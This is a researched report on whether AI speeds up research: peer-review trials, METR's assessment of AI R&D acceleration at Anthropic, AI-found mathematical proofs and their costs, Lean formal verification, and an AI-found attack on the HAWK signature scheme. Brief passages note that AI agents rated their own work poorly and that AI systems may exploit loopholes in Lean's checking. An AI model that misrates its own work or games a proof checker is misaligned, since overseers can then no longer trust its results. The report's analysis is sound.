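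Trials of AI in peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers before publication, have been much larger, but they did not time the work. In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML banned some reviewers from using AI and let others use it to understand papers and polish their text, assigning the rule at random for part of the pool. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference in scores or in the share of papers accepted, which was about 27 percent under both rules. Where AI was allowed, reviews were 5.5 to 7 percent longer, and the people overseeing the reviews rated them very slightly better. Reviewers who used AI said it saved them time.

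In an anonymous survey, 22.5 percent of the reviewers who were banned from using AI admitted to using it, compared with 91.5 percent of those who were allowed to. A program that detects AI-written text found a smaller gap. It classified 52 percent of the reviews written under the ban as human-written, compared with 37 percent of the others. The two groups may therefore have used AI more similarly than their rules suggest, which would hide part of any effect.

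Two other experiments gave researchers AI feedback they had not asked for. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), an AI system commented on over 20,000 reviews at the ICLR conference. About 27 percent of the reviewers made changes, and their reviews grew by 80 words on average. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) took 31,020 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and emailed AI comments on about half of them to their authors. Those authors posted 12.55 percent more revised versions over the next month than authors who got no email, which is only one extra revision for every 200 papers. The effect was concentrated among early-career authors and those outside English-speaking countries. Both experiments show that AI feedback can prompt people to do more work, which may improve papers but doesn't save time.

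### What the clock misses

A task can take less time because the result is worse. Some developers in METR's second trial said the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they had used AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual output rose, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of failures per code change all grew several times faster. These data don't come from a randomised trial, so AI may not be the cause. If it is, colleagues do much of the extra work. METR's first trial counted the time developers spent fixing problems a reviewer had found, but not the reviewer's time.

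AI can also make work better but slower. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) describes pilots in which researchers had Google's AI tool check their papers. About 35 percent of those with theory papers found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. A trial that timed only the writing would count those fixes as lost time, even if they saved other researchers from building on a faulty proof.

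People also choose different work when AI makes some tasks faster. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of data, which would have taken a long time by hand but isn't important to the project. Suppose the researcher's usual work takes 40 hours a week without AI and 30 with it, and the 10 hours saved go on displays that would have taken 50 hours by hand. The speed-up is 1.33 on the usual work and 2.25 on everything the researcher does that week, because 90 hours of work now take 40. If the displays are useless, the value of the week's work hasn't increased. A trial that fixes the tasks in advance can measure the speed-up on the usual work, but it can't measure how well people use the time they save.

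By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a project reduces the total work only in proportion to that part's share. If programming takes up 30 percent of the work and AI cuts that part by 18 percent, as it did for METR's returning developers, the whole project takes only about 5 percent less work. Even gains at many steps may not be enough to finish a project if one step remains too hard. In the biology trial, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The exception was the last step of assembling DNA, which participants had to complete to finish the core workflow.

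## Has AI made AI research itself faster?

Randomised trials can measure how AI affects one task or one person, but not whether a whole field is moving faster. That requires comparing the field's rate of progress before and after AI became useful, and working out how much of the difference AI caused. The most thorough attempt so far covers AI research at one company, Anthropic.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers this estimate very uncertain and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

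### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

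METR's access had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR could disclose where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but not what had been redacted. METR writes that much of the redacted material "had multiple plausible interpretations". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

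### How the capability index measures the pace

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, because any single benchmark becomes too easy for new models within a few years. It estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so a model scores highly if it does well on tests where other models do poorly. Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI, which includes models it has not released.

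METR found that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong thread with redrawn versions of METR's chart, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year. Given METR's ratio, that implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

The confidence interval reflects uncertainty about each model's score, but not about which models belong in the comparison or how the index is scaled. An index point has no natural size the way a dollar or an hour does. If the hardest benchmarks are further apart in difficulty than the index assumes, recent models have improved more than their scores suggest, and less if the benchmarks are closer together. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted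 the data about equally well.

An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost nothing had changed. The index alone therefore can't show that progress has doubled, and METR's judgement also rests on evidence it could not publish.

The estimate also falls, to 1.4, when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and make 1.4 the more accurate estimate. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are, in which case the joint comparison would understate the rise and 1.9 would be closer.

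A company that trains one unusually good model gets a jump in its scores, which is different from a lasting increase in speed. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, looked like such a jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that this was a defensible reading of the public models alone, but that the unreleased models rule it out. Adding the unreleased models, which METR plotted by the day most employees could start using them, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

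But progress may have both jumped and settled into a faster trend. dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matches the chart well. Under this reading, progress has sped up by less than a factor of two, and part of the past year's gain won't happen again.

### Why METR thinks AI is the main cause

More computing power could explain the faster progress of Anthropic's models only if it grew faster than before, because AI companies train with more of it every year and steady growth should produce steady progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, which had internal figures on training computing, is confident that faster growth in computing does not explain the acceleration.

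With training compute ruled out, the remaining possible causes are more or better human research and help from AI. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent by its subjective estimate. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that METR's reasons for it were redacted. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

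The interviews give some idea of how AI could speed up AI research. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea could take two days, but that with AI they now test far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

If progress is twice as fast as before and AI causes 80 percent of the acceleration, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI's own speed-up factor is therefore 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The table shows the same calculation for METR's other figures.

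| Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Pace without AI | Speed-up factor from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (the low figure that would not surprise METR) | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 (with all developers' models) | 1.08 | 1.3 |
| 2 (METR's main conclusion) | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 (the high figure that would not surprise METR) | 1.4 | 2.1 |

These factors exclude the help AI already gave before October 2025, so they slightly understate the speed-up compared with having no AI at all. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. METR's main conclusion is well above that range, but its low figure is within it, so the pessimists could still be right.

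### Did Anthropic merely catch up?

The LessWrong user nostalgebraist offers the most interesting rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. Anthropic's speed-up may be no more than the gain from large-scale reasoning training, arriving a year later than OpenAI's. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Capabilities Index started rising about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI assistants with that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic had no such speed-up in 2024, but the one it had in late 2025 looks similar, with a sudden doubling of the slope and a roughly straight line before and after.

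Independent work by Epoch AI supports part of this. It found that reasoning models as a group jumped once and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, though several training changes happened at about the same time and other curves fit nearly as well. A late start would also explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included.

METR agrees that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but it disagrees about why Anthropic was still moving at the faster rate a year later, which it attributes mostly to AI. OpenAI's trend also stayed steep after 2024, apparently without much help from AI agents, so the sustained pace is weak evidence for either side.

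If better training methods caused a single change of slope, Anthropic's scores should keep rising along a straight line, but if AI is the cause, the line should bend upwards as each model gives its developers more help than the last. One year of scores from a few models is too little to tell a straight line from a slightly curved one. For now, the case for AI as the main cause depends heavily on METR's reading of evidence that outsiders can't see. METR's judgement deserves some weight because it has a good record of publishing results that AI companies would not have liked, such as the 19 percent slowdown.

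### Anthropic's own measures

Anthropic had published several measures of its own before METR's assessment, and most of them suggest much larger gains.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality. AI-written code can be longer than it needs to be, and people write more code when it takes little effort, including code of little value.

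METR researcher Kwa (2026) nevertheless thinks the figure is informative. He calculates that if a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, every standard economic model implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. For example, suppose research output is a geometric mean in which code has a weight of one third. Eight times as much code then doubles output if everything else stays the same, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, which depends heavily on his assumption about code quality.

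Anthropic also asked 130 of its staff how much more they got done with AI, and the median answer was four times as much. Surveys like this have a poor record, as with the programmers who felt faster but worked more slowly. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey, used in Anthropic's February risk report, for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff later put the speed-up from the best internal model at about 12 times on average in October. They voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

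Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a literal fourfold gain would make the AI as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings and while thinking. The post describes this as very unlikely. A person can easily produce four times as much of something without being four times as useful, so the staff and their critics may partly be answering different questions.

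A third measure is an automation index, which sorts research work into levels by how much of it Claude does and whether Claude or a person leads. In August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of the work. This measure is closer than the others to the automation share in Jones's model, but Claude also did most of the rating. The agents in the CORE-Bench tests judged their own work poorly, and an AI that rates the work of another copy of itself may misjudge it in similar ways.

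The index could mislead even if every rating were correct. If a team does 74 tasks a month and Claude adds 26 that nobody would have bothered with, Claude leads 26 percent of the work, but the team still does all 74 of its old tasks. If Claude had instead taken over 26 percent of the human tasks, at the productivity of existing machines, Jones's formula would give a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, assuming machines started with half of tasks and a third of spending. METR's account is also mainly about AI helping people do research, although staff described early signs of more independent work in some parts of model training.

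Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's figures on code were unaudited and came out days after the company filed to go public. A company about to sell shares has an interest in looking fast, but Anthropic also had a reason to look slow, because its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic reaches that threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

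Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks it has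 already met.

### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

The estimates that AI makes researchers 12 times as productive and model progress 2 times as fast can both be roughly right, because researchers' work is only one of the things that improve models. Cotra works through the reasoning step by step.

A model's capability depends on the amount of computing used to train it multiplied by how efficiently its algorithms use that computing, so the growth rates of the two (in logarithms) add. If better algorithms account for two thirds of past progress and more computing for one third, and computing keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress (2.5 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 2). If algorithms account for only half, they have to improve 3 times as fast.

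Finding better algorithms takes computing for experiments as well as researchers' work. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and combine as a geometric mean, which is θ = 0 in Jones's notation. With the same computing, researchers would then have to work about 6 times as fast (2.5²) to make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, and 9 times as fast to make them improve 3 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI, she estimates that AI speeds up researchers' work by a factor of 4 to 9. If AI causes 80 percent of the acceleration, as METR guesses, the same calculation gives about 4, which happens to match the staff survey.

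Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10, because a field that moves faster also uses up its easier ideas faster. The number of human researchers grows at about its old rate, so the help from AI has to keep increasing to sustain the faster pace. She notes that 10 is close to the 12 from the Slack polls. I would not read much into the match, because both numbers are rough.

θ matters much more here than it did for small gains. With Jones's usual value of −1 and a fixed amount of computing for experiments, even infinitely fast researchers could at most double the rate at which algorithms improve, but Cotra's calculation requires it to rise at least 2.5 times. If METR is right about the doubling and about AI's share in it, then either the bottlenecks in AI research are weaker than Jones assumes, or AI also helps researchers get more out of each experiment. The TasteVal results, where the best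 model needed less computing than experts to reach the same result, make the second explanation plausible. Someone confident that bottlenecks are strong could equally conclude that METR's estimate is too high.

METR looked for bottlenecks and, according to Lorica, found no obvious ones that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic redacted this analysis, which would have been useful well beyond AI research.

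### What is known about OpenAI

No outside group has published a comparable study of another AI company. One view on Redwood Research's blog is that Anthropic gets a larger speed-up than OpenAI because its best internal models help engineers more. A reader disagreed, finding OpenAI's models better at difficult algorithms and Claude better at long routine jobs.

However, OpenAI and Google have released data on the length of the tasks their models complete inside the companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these with the time horizons predicted from the models' scores on the Capabilities Index. At an 80 percent success rate, the predicted horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as those Google observed. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would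 suggest.

The gap in length doesn't by itself contradict an acceleration, since a model can be far worse at messy work than at benchmarks and still be improving at both. Tasks inside a company also differ from METR's in how people choose and time them. The slow growth is more of a problem, because if the index rises quickly while performance on real research rises slowly, a doubled slope on the index overstates how much faster useful abilities are improving. For this reason, METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Anthropic's own data are more encouraging. Claude's success rate on the company's least clearly specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May.

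### Is faster also more efficient?

Anthropic is spending far more than it used to, so faster progress need not mean more progress per dollar. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a page of short findings, puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, a rise of about fourfold a year.

If research effort quadruples in a year and the pace of progress doubles, research productivity as Bloom and his co-authors define it falls by half. Without the acceleration, it would have fallen by three quarters. These numbers are only illustrative, because much of the computing serves customers and published figures don't separate out research. But AI could be helping a great deal even if each dollar buys less progress than it did the year before.

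The better comparison is with the same research in the same year without AI. Suppose AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast and running it takes up a fifth of the research budget. Without AI, the company would spend 80 percent as much and make 1/1.7 of the progress, so AI multiplies progress per dollar by 1.7 × 0.8, or about 1.4. The gain would disappear if AI's share of the budget reached about 40 percent, or about 17 percent if AI made progress only 1.2 times as fast, as in the low case. A company whose staff use its largest models all day could plausibly reach 17 percent.

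Progress per hour of researcher time has almost certainly gone up. Progress per dollar has probably gone up too, if METR's main conclusion is right, but nobody can confirm this without knowing how much Anthropic spends on AI for its own research. The part of the acceleration that came from hiring isn't an efficiency gain.

### Why other fields may gain less

AI research is close to an ideal field for AI to speed up, because its experiments run on computers and a researcher can often test a small version of an idea within a day. Drug developers could gain much less from the same AI.

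AI companies also have advantages as users of AI. Their staff get new models before anyone else, know the models' weaknesses, and can train the next model to do their own work better. The companies can also pay for far more computing than most laboratories. A university biologist with a standard subscription has none of these advantages, so even in other kinds of computer-based research the gains may be smaller and come later.

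The way progress is measured also favours AI research. METR's index measures how well models do on benchmarks, and developers can train models on similar, automatically graded tasks. Improvement on such tasks is a real result, but a narrower one than a working drug or a cheaper battery. Medicine would probably also appear to progress faster if a study counted only how well laboratories did on their own internal tests.

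Faster AI research can still help other fields by giving them better tools sooner. If AI developers worked at twice the old pace through the end of 2030, scientists in other fields would by then have models that would otherwise have arrived about four years later. How much those models would speed up a field depends on what else its researchers have to wait for.

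## Has AI raised productivity in mathematics and theoretical computer science?

Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists (who study what computers can and can't do efficiently) need no laboratories, patients or prototypes, so they have very little to wait for. A computer can also check many of their results. If AI makes any research more efficient by 2030, theirs should therefore be among the first to benefit.

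AI has very probably raised the number of problems solved per dollar in these fields. It is much less clear whether mathematicians understand more per dollar, because people still have to read the proofs.

### Two proofs from autumn 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it need not. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can form a shrinking vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so the equations must at some point stop describing the fluid correctly. The proof settles one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

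OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents working in parallel found the proof in 88 hours, and how another model took 17 more hours to turn it into a form that a computer could check. OpenAI's staff steered the search throughout. They told some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a similar problem for the Euler equations, which leave out friction. Staff then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and passed the best ideas from each group to the others.

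Scientific American credits the idea of using the outside force to two human mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Most experts leave this force out because they expect it to make no difference. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had already used the idea, with help from Anthropic's models, to solve a version of the Euler problem. In November they proved that Navier–Stokes flows can blow up even without an outside force, again with a lot of help from AI, as Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). Because both teams relied on AI, we can learn little from their race about how long people would have taken alone.

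OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents produced about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes, which would cost $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. Willison calculates $15 million for the whole effort, including the problems the agents failed to solve. Both figures are rough, since OpenAI used a stronger internal model whose running cost is unknown.

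The second proof comes from theoretical computer science. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses. The conjecture implies that for many problems, no fast algorithm can approximate the best solution even slightly better than the standard ones do, assuming, as nearly all experts do, that the hardest puzzles with easily checked answers have no fast solution. For example, suppose a company wants to monitor as few computers as possible while covering at least one end of every cable in its network. A simple method never uses more than twice the minimum number, and researchers can now stop looking for a fast method with a noticeably better guarantee. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

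### What did OpenAI's October release cost per result?

The Unique Games proof was part of a much larger release. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. The model produced 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, about 9.3 percent of the total. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 5.9 percent of those attempted.

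Even a 9.3 percent success rate can save effort when the alternative is very slow. If a problem would take a mathematician a year, or about 2,000 hours, then by the break-even rule AI saves effort as long as setting up and checking each attempt takes less than 186 hours. A single prompt takes minutes, so nearly all of that time is available for checking.

The computing was cheap too, at least for the successes. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly price that at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI's earlier release in August, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, puts the cost of finding all ten results at about $2,000, or $200 each, which is within that range.

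However, the October average appears to cover only problems on which the model made progress. The true cost per result also depends on how much computing the model used on the other 3,628 or so problems. The table shows three possibilities.

| Computing spent on each failed problem | Cost per problem with any progress | Cost per full solution |
|---|---|---|
| None counted | $100 to $1,000 | $160 to $1,600 |
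| As much as on a success | $1,100 to $11,000 | $1,700 to $17,000 |
| Three times as much as on a success | $3,000 to $30,000 | $4,800 to $48,000 |

At $100 an hour, even $48,000 pays for only about three months of a mathematician's time, and mathematicians had already spent far longer than that on the best-known problems on the list. Other problems may have had little attention. Epoch AI points out in *FrontierMath*, its collection of open problems for testing AI, that a solved problem is difficult to interpret without knowing how hard people had tried to solve it.

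The table leaves out the cost of training the model and the staff time spent choosing 4,000 problems and preparing the papers, neither of which OpenAI has published. OpenAI released prompts for only ten of the results, and outsiders can't use the model to measure the costs themselves. So the table gives a plausible range for the cost of computing, but nobody outside OpenAI can work out the total cost per result. Training adds less to the cost of each result if the same model does a lot of other work, but customers will eventually have to pay for the training.

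The error rate is also uncertain. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers, or 0.4 percent, within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. Leech and colleagues count 14 more papers that needed repairs in the first few days, which brings the share with known problems to 2.4 percent. The true share is probably higher, since few people can have read many of the papers closely by then.

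### Letting a computer check the proof

About 45 percent of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier theorems by the rules of logic. A person then has to read only the theorem's statement and the definitions it relies on, however long the proof is.

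This can save a lot of work. One 199-page paper in the release proves a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The formal statement of this result is nine lines long and uses a definition from Mathlib, a library that Lean's users share. Someone who knows Lean can read nine lines in a few minutes, while checking 199 pages by hand might take weeks.

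The nine lines still matter, because Lean can confirm a correct proof of the wrong statement. For example, if a mistake in the definition of "smooth flow" means that no flow can satisfy it, any claim about all smooth flows becomes trivially true. AI systems may also look for loopholes, and Lean recently had a bug that could have let a false proof through. AI-written Lean code therefore needs a few tests before anyone relies on it, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. By mid-November, nobody had run these tests systematically on OpenAI's release. Still, none of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code.

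In an invented example, an expert needs 40 hours to check an ordinary paper but 4 hours to check one with Lean code. Checking all 722 papers without Lean would take about 29,000 hours, or more than 14 years of one person's work. If 45 percent of them had Lean code, it would take about 17,000 hours, with over 90 percent of that time spent on the papers without it. At $100 an hour, the checking would cost about $4,600 per problem, which is more than the model's computing cost unless the failed attempts were expensive.

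AI can also write Lean code for existing proofs, which used to be extremely slow. The best test so far is the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite systems of symmetries. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that translated it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues on the project's website, lists 31 contributors. The translation therefore took at most 744 days of human work (31 people for 24 days), or about three working years. The project also exposed a problem in a published argument, which the Lean proof avoids by taking a different route.

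Fermat's Last Theorem allows a more direct comparison between AI and people. *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026) reports that in 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had a five-year grant of about £934,000 to write the proof in Lean, and planned only to reduce it to results known in the 1980s. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete Lean proof. Its report *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) says that dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. Unless the computing cost more than the grant, AI did more of the same task for less money. This is some of the clearest evidence of higher productivity in mathematics, because there was already a budget for people to do the task.

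The value of such work depends on how people use it. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents a 7,500-page reference on algebraic geometry as 16 million lines of code that mathematicians and AI agents can use directly in new proofs. But Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, warn against translating everything as quickly as possible. They think a coordinated effort could greatly expand mathematical discovery, while a careless one would waste resources at best and more likely do lasting damage. For instance, poorly chosen definitions would be hard to change once thousands of proofs used them.

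### An attack with a published price

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented an attack on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which show who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack, which effectively halves HAWK's key strength. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for signatures that quantum computers can't forge, and experts had reviewed it for two years without finding the attack.

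The attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing at public prices. A researcher who did not specialize in this type of cryptography gave the model occasional guidance, according to The Hacker News (2026). At $100 an hour, the same money would pay an expert for about six months. No expert had already found the attack, but one might have found it in that time, since the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) describes it as an extension of well-known tools without fundamentally new mathematics.

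The result was also easy to check, because the attack comes with a program that breaks a deliberately weakened version of HAWK within hours. Versions with larger keys remain impractical to attack, but larger keys make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

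The $100,000, like the average for OpenAI's October results, covers only a successful attempt and leaves out any failures. Anthropic gives a similar figure for a second attack, on a weakened form of the widely used AES cipher. If the company had to try five schemes for each successful attack, each success would cost about $500,000, which could still be worth it if it kept a weak scheme out of millions of devices.

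### Does solving a problem count as progress?

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* in September 2026. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark, because a solution is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

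The number of solved problems was a good proxy for understanding when people wrote all the proofs. Anyone who solved a famous problem usually had to understand something new, and could then teach it to others. Attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, helped create much of algebraic number theory more than a century before anyone succeeded. When an AI finds a proof in three hours, there may be no one who understands it, so the number of solved problems can rise quickly while understanding hardly changes.

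Aaronson agrees that human understanding should stay central, but he defends the October release. He knows of no direct practical use for any of the results. One is a method for computing the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, but the method's theoretical advantage is so slight that he doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. Still, he has no doubt that if mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 cases, they could do new things with them, some of practical value. He also mocks a statement by the Association for Human Mathematics that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" by imagining the mathematician G. H. Hardy saying it to Ramanujan, who was self-taught and sent Hardy pages of unsolicited formulas.

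Some answers are useful even if nobody understands the proof. Many published theorems assume something about the Riemann hypothesis, and Leech and colleagues note that the partial version in OpenAI's release removes this assumption from many of them. Four other papers in the release already cite it. Similarly, people can stop using HAWK without deeply understanding the attack on it.

AI might also help people understand its proofs, or build on them without human help. Aaronson mentions the second possibility, but without enthusiasm. Whether AI has made mathematical research more efficient depends on what its funders want. AI has already made a large difference if they want answers, but if they want people to understand more, the medallists are right that a list of solved problems is weak evidence of progress.

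### Reading becomes the slow task

An expert may need weeks to understand a proof, even one that a computer has checked, and the work can extend to other papers. OpenAI's 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem proves that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so an expert has to read all three papers to follow the whole argument.

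Suppose mathematicians spend half their research time finding proofs and half reading, checking and explaining them. If AI finds all the proofs and they spend all their time on the rest, they can absorb twice as many results as before. But if AI-written papers take twice as long to understand as human ones, they will absorb only as many results as before.

Better writing may therefore do more for mathematics than more proofs would. OpenAI has promised clearer papers and better citations in future releases, and it plans to fund workshops on understanding major AI results. Formalisation can also help. FrenzyMath's *A Formalization at Large* (2026) describes how a team translated a proof by the little-known author Renrui Qi into Lean, and repaired and refined the argument so that mathematicians could review it sooner. But nobody has measured whether mathematicians are reading proofs faster,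 so we can't tell how much of the gain in solving problems benefits the field as a whole.

### Are famous problems like ordinary research?

Famous open problems are unusually well suited to AI because they are already stated precisely, mathematicians agree that they matter, and a solution is easy to recognise. In ordinary research, a mathematician may spend months finding the right definition or working out which statement is worth proving. An AI that solves 9 percent of a list of known problems might be much less useful for this work.

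A test called First Proof came closer to ordinary research. In February 2026, eleven leading mathematicians published ten problems from their own unpublished work. *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* (Harvey, 2026) reports that OpenAI probably solved at least five, after withdrawing one earlier claim. People influenced the result somewhat, since OpenAI chose the best of several attempts on some problems and passed messages between two models. The mathematicians had also already turned their research into precise questions. But the problems weren't famous, and OpenAI's models have improved a great deal since.

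Leech and colleagues classify only 21 percent of the October results as counterexamples, which a computer can often find by trying many cases. The rest are mostly general proofs, which are much closer to what mathematicians usually write. These results are evidence against the common suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples.

Ordinary mathematicians can already buy some of the AI ability behind these gains, which is not limited to one company's secret model. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, said a publicly available Claude Fable model reproduced about half of OpenAI's August results within 24 hours, using a generic prompt and no internet.

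The implications for other fields are less clear. Marcus (2026) argues in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that OpenAI's success could be a step towards general intelligence, or merely a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that works only where a computer can check the answers. The HAWK attack shows that AI can also succeed without a formal proof, but a computer could still test that result within hours. A chemist who has to make and test a new compound can't check a result that quickly.

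## How far do laboratory work and clinical trials limit the gain?

Drug developers find out whether a medicine works by giving it to patients and waiting, often for years. AI has sped up much of the work before human trials but has so far done little for the trials themselves. Materials scientists have a similar problem, because AI can propose new compounds far faster than anyone can make them.

### From target to approved drug

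A drug project usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body that seems to drive a disease. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target, improve the compound, and test it in cells and animals. If it looks safe, the company tests it on people in three phases and then asks a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for approval.

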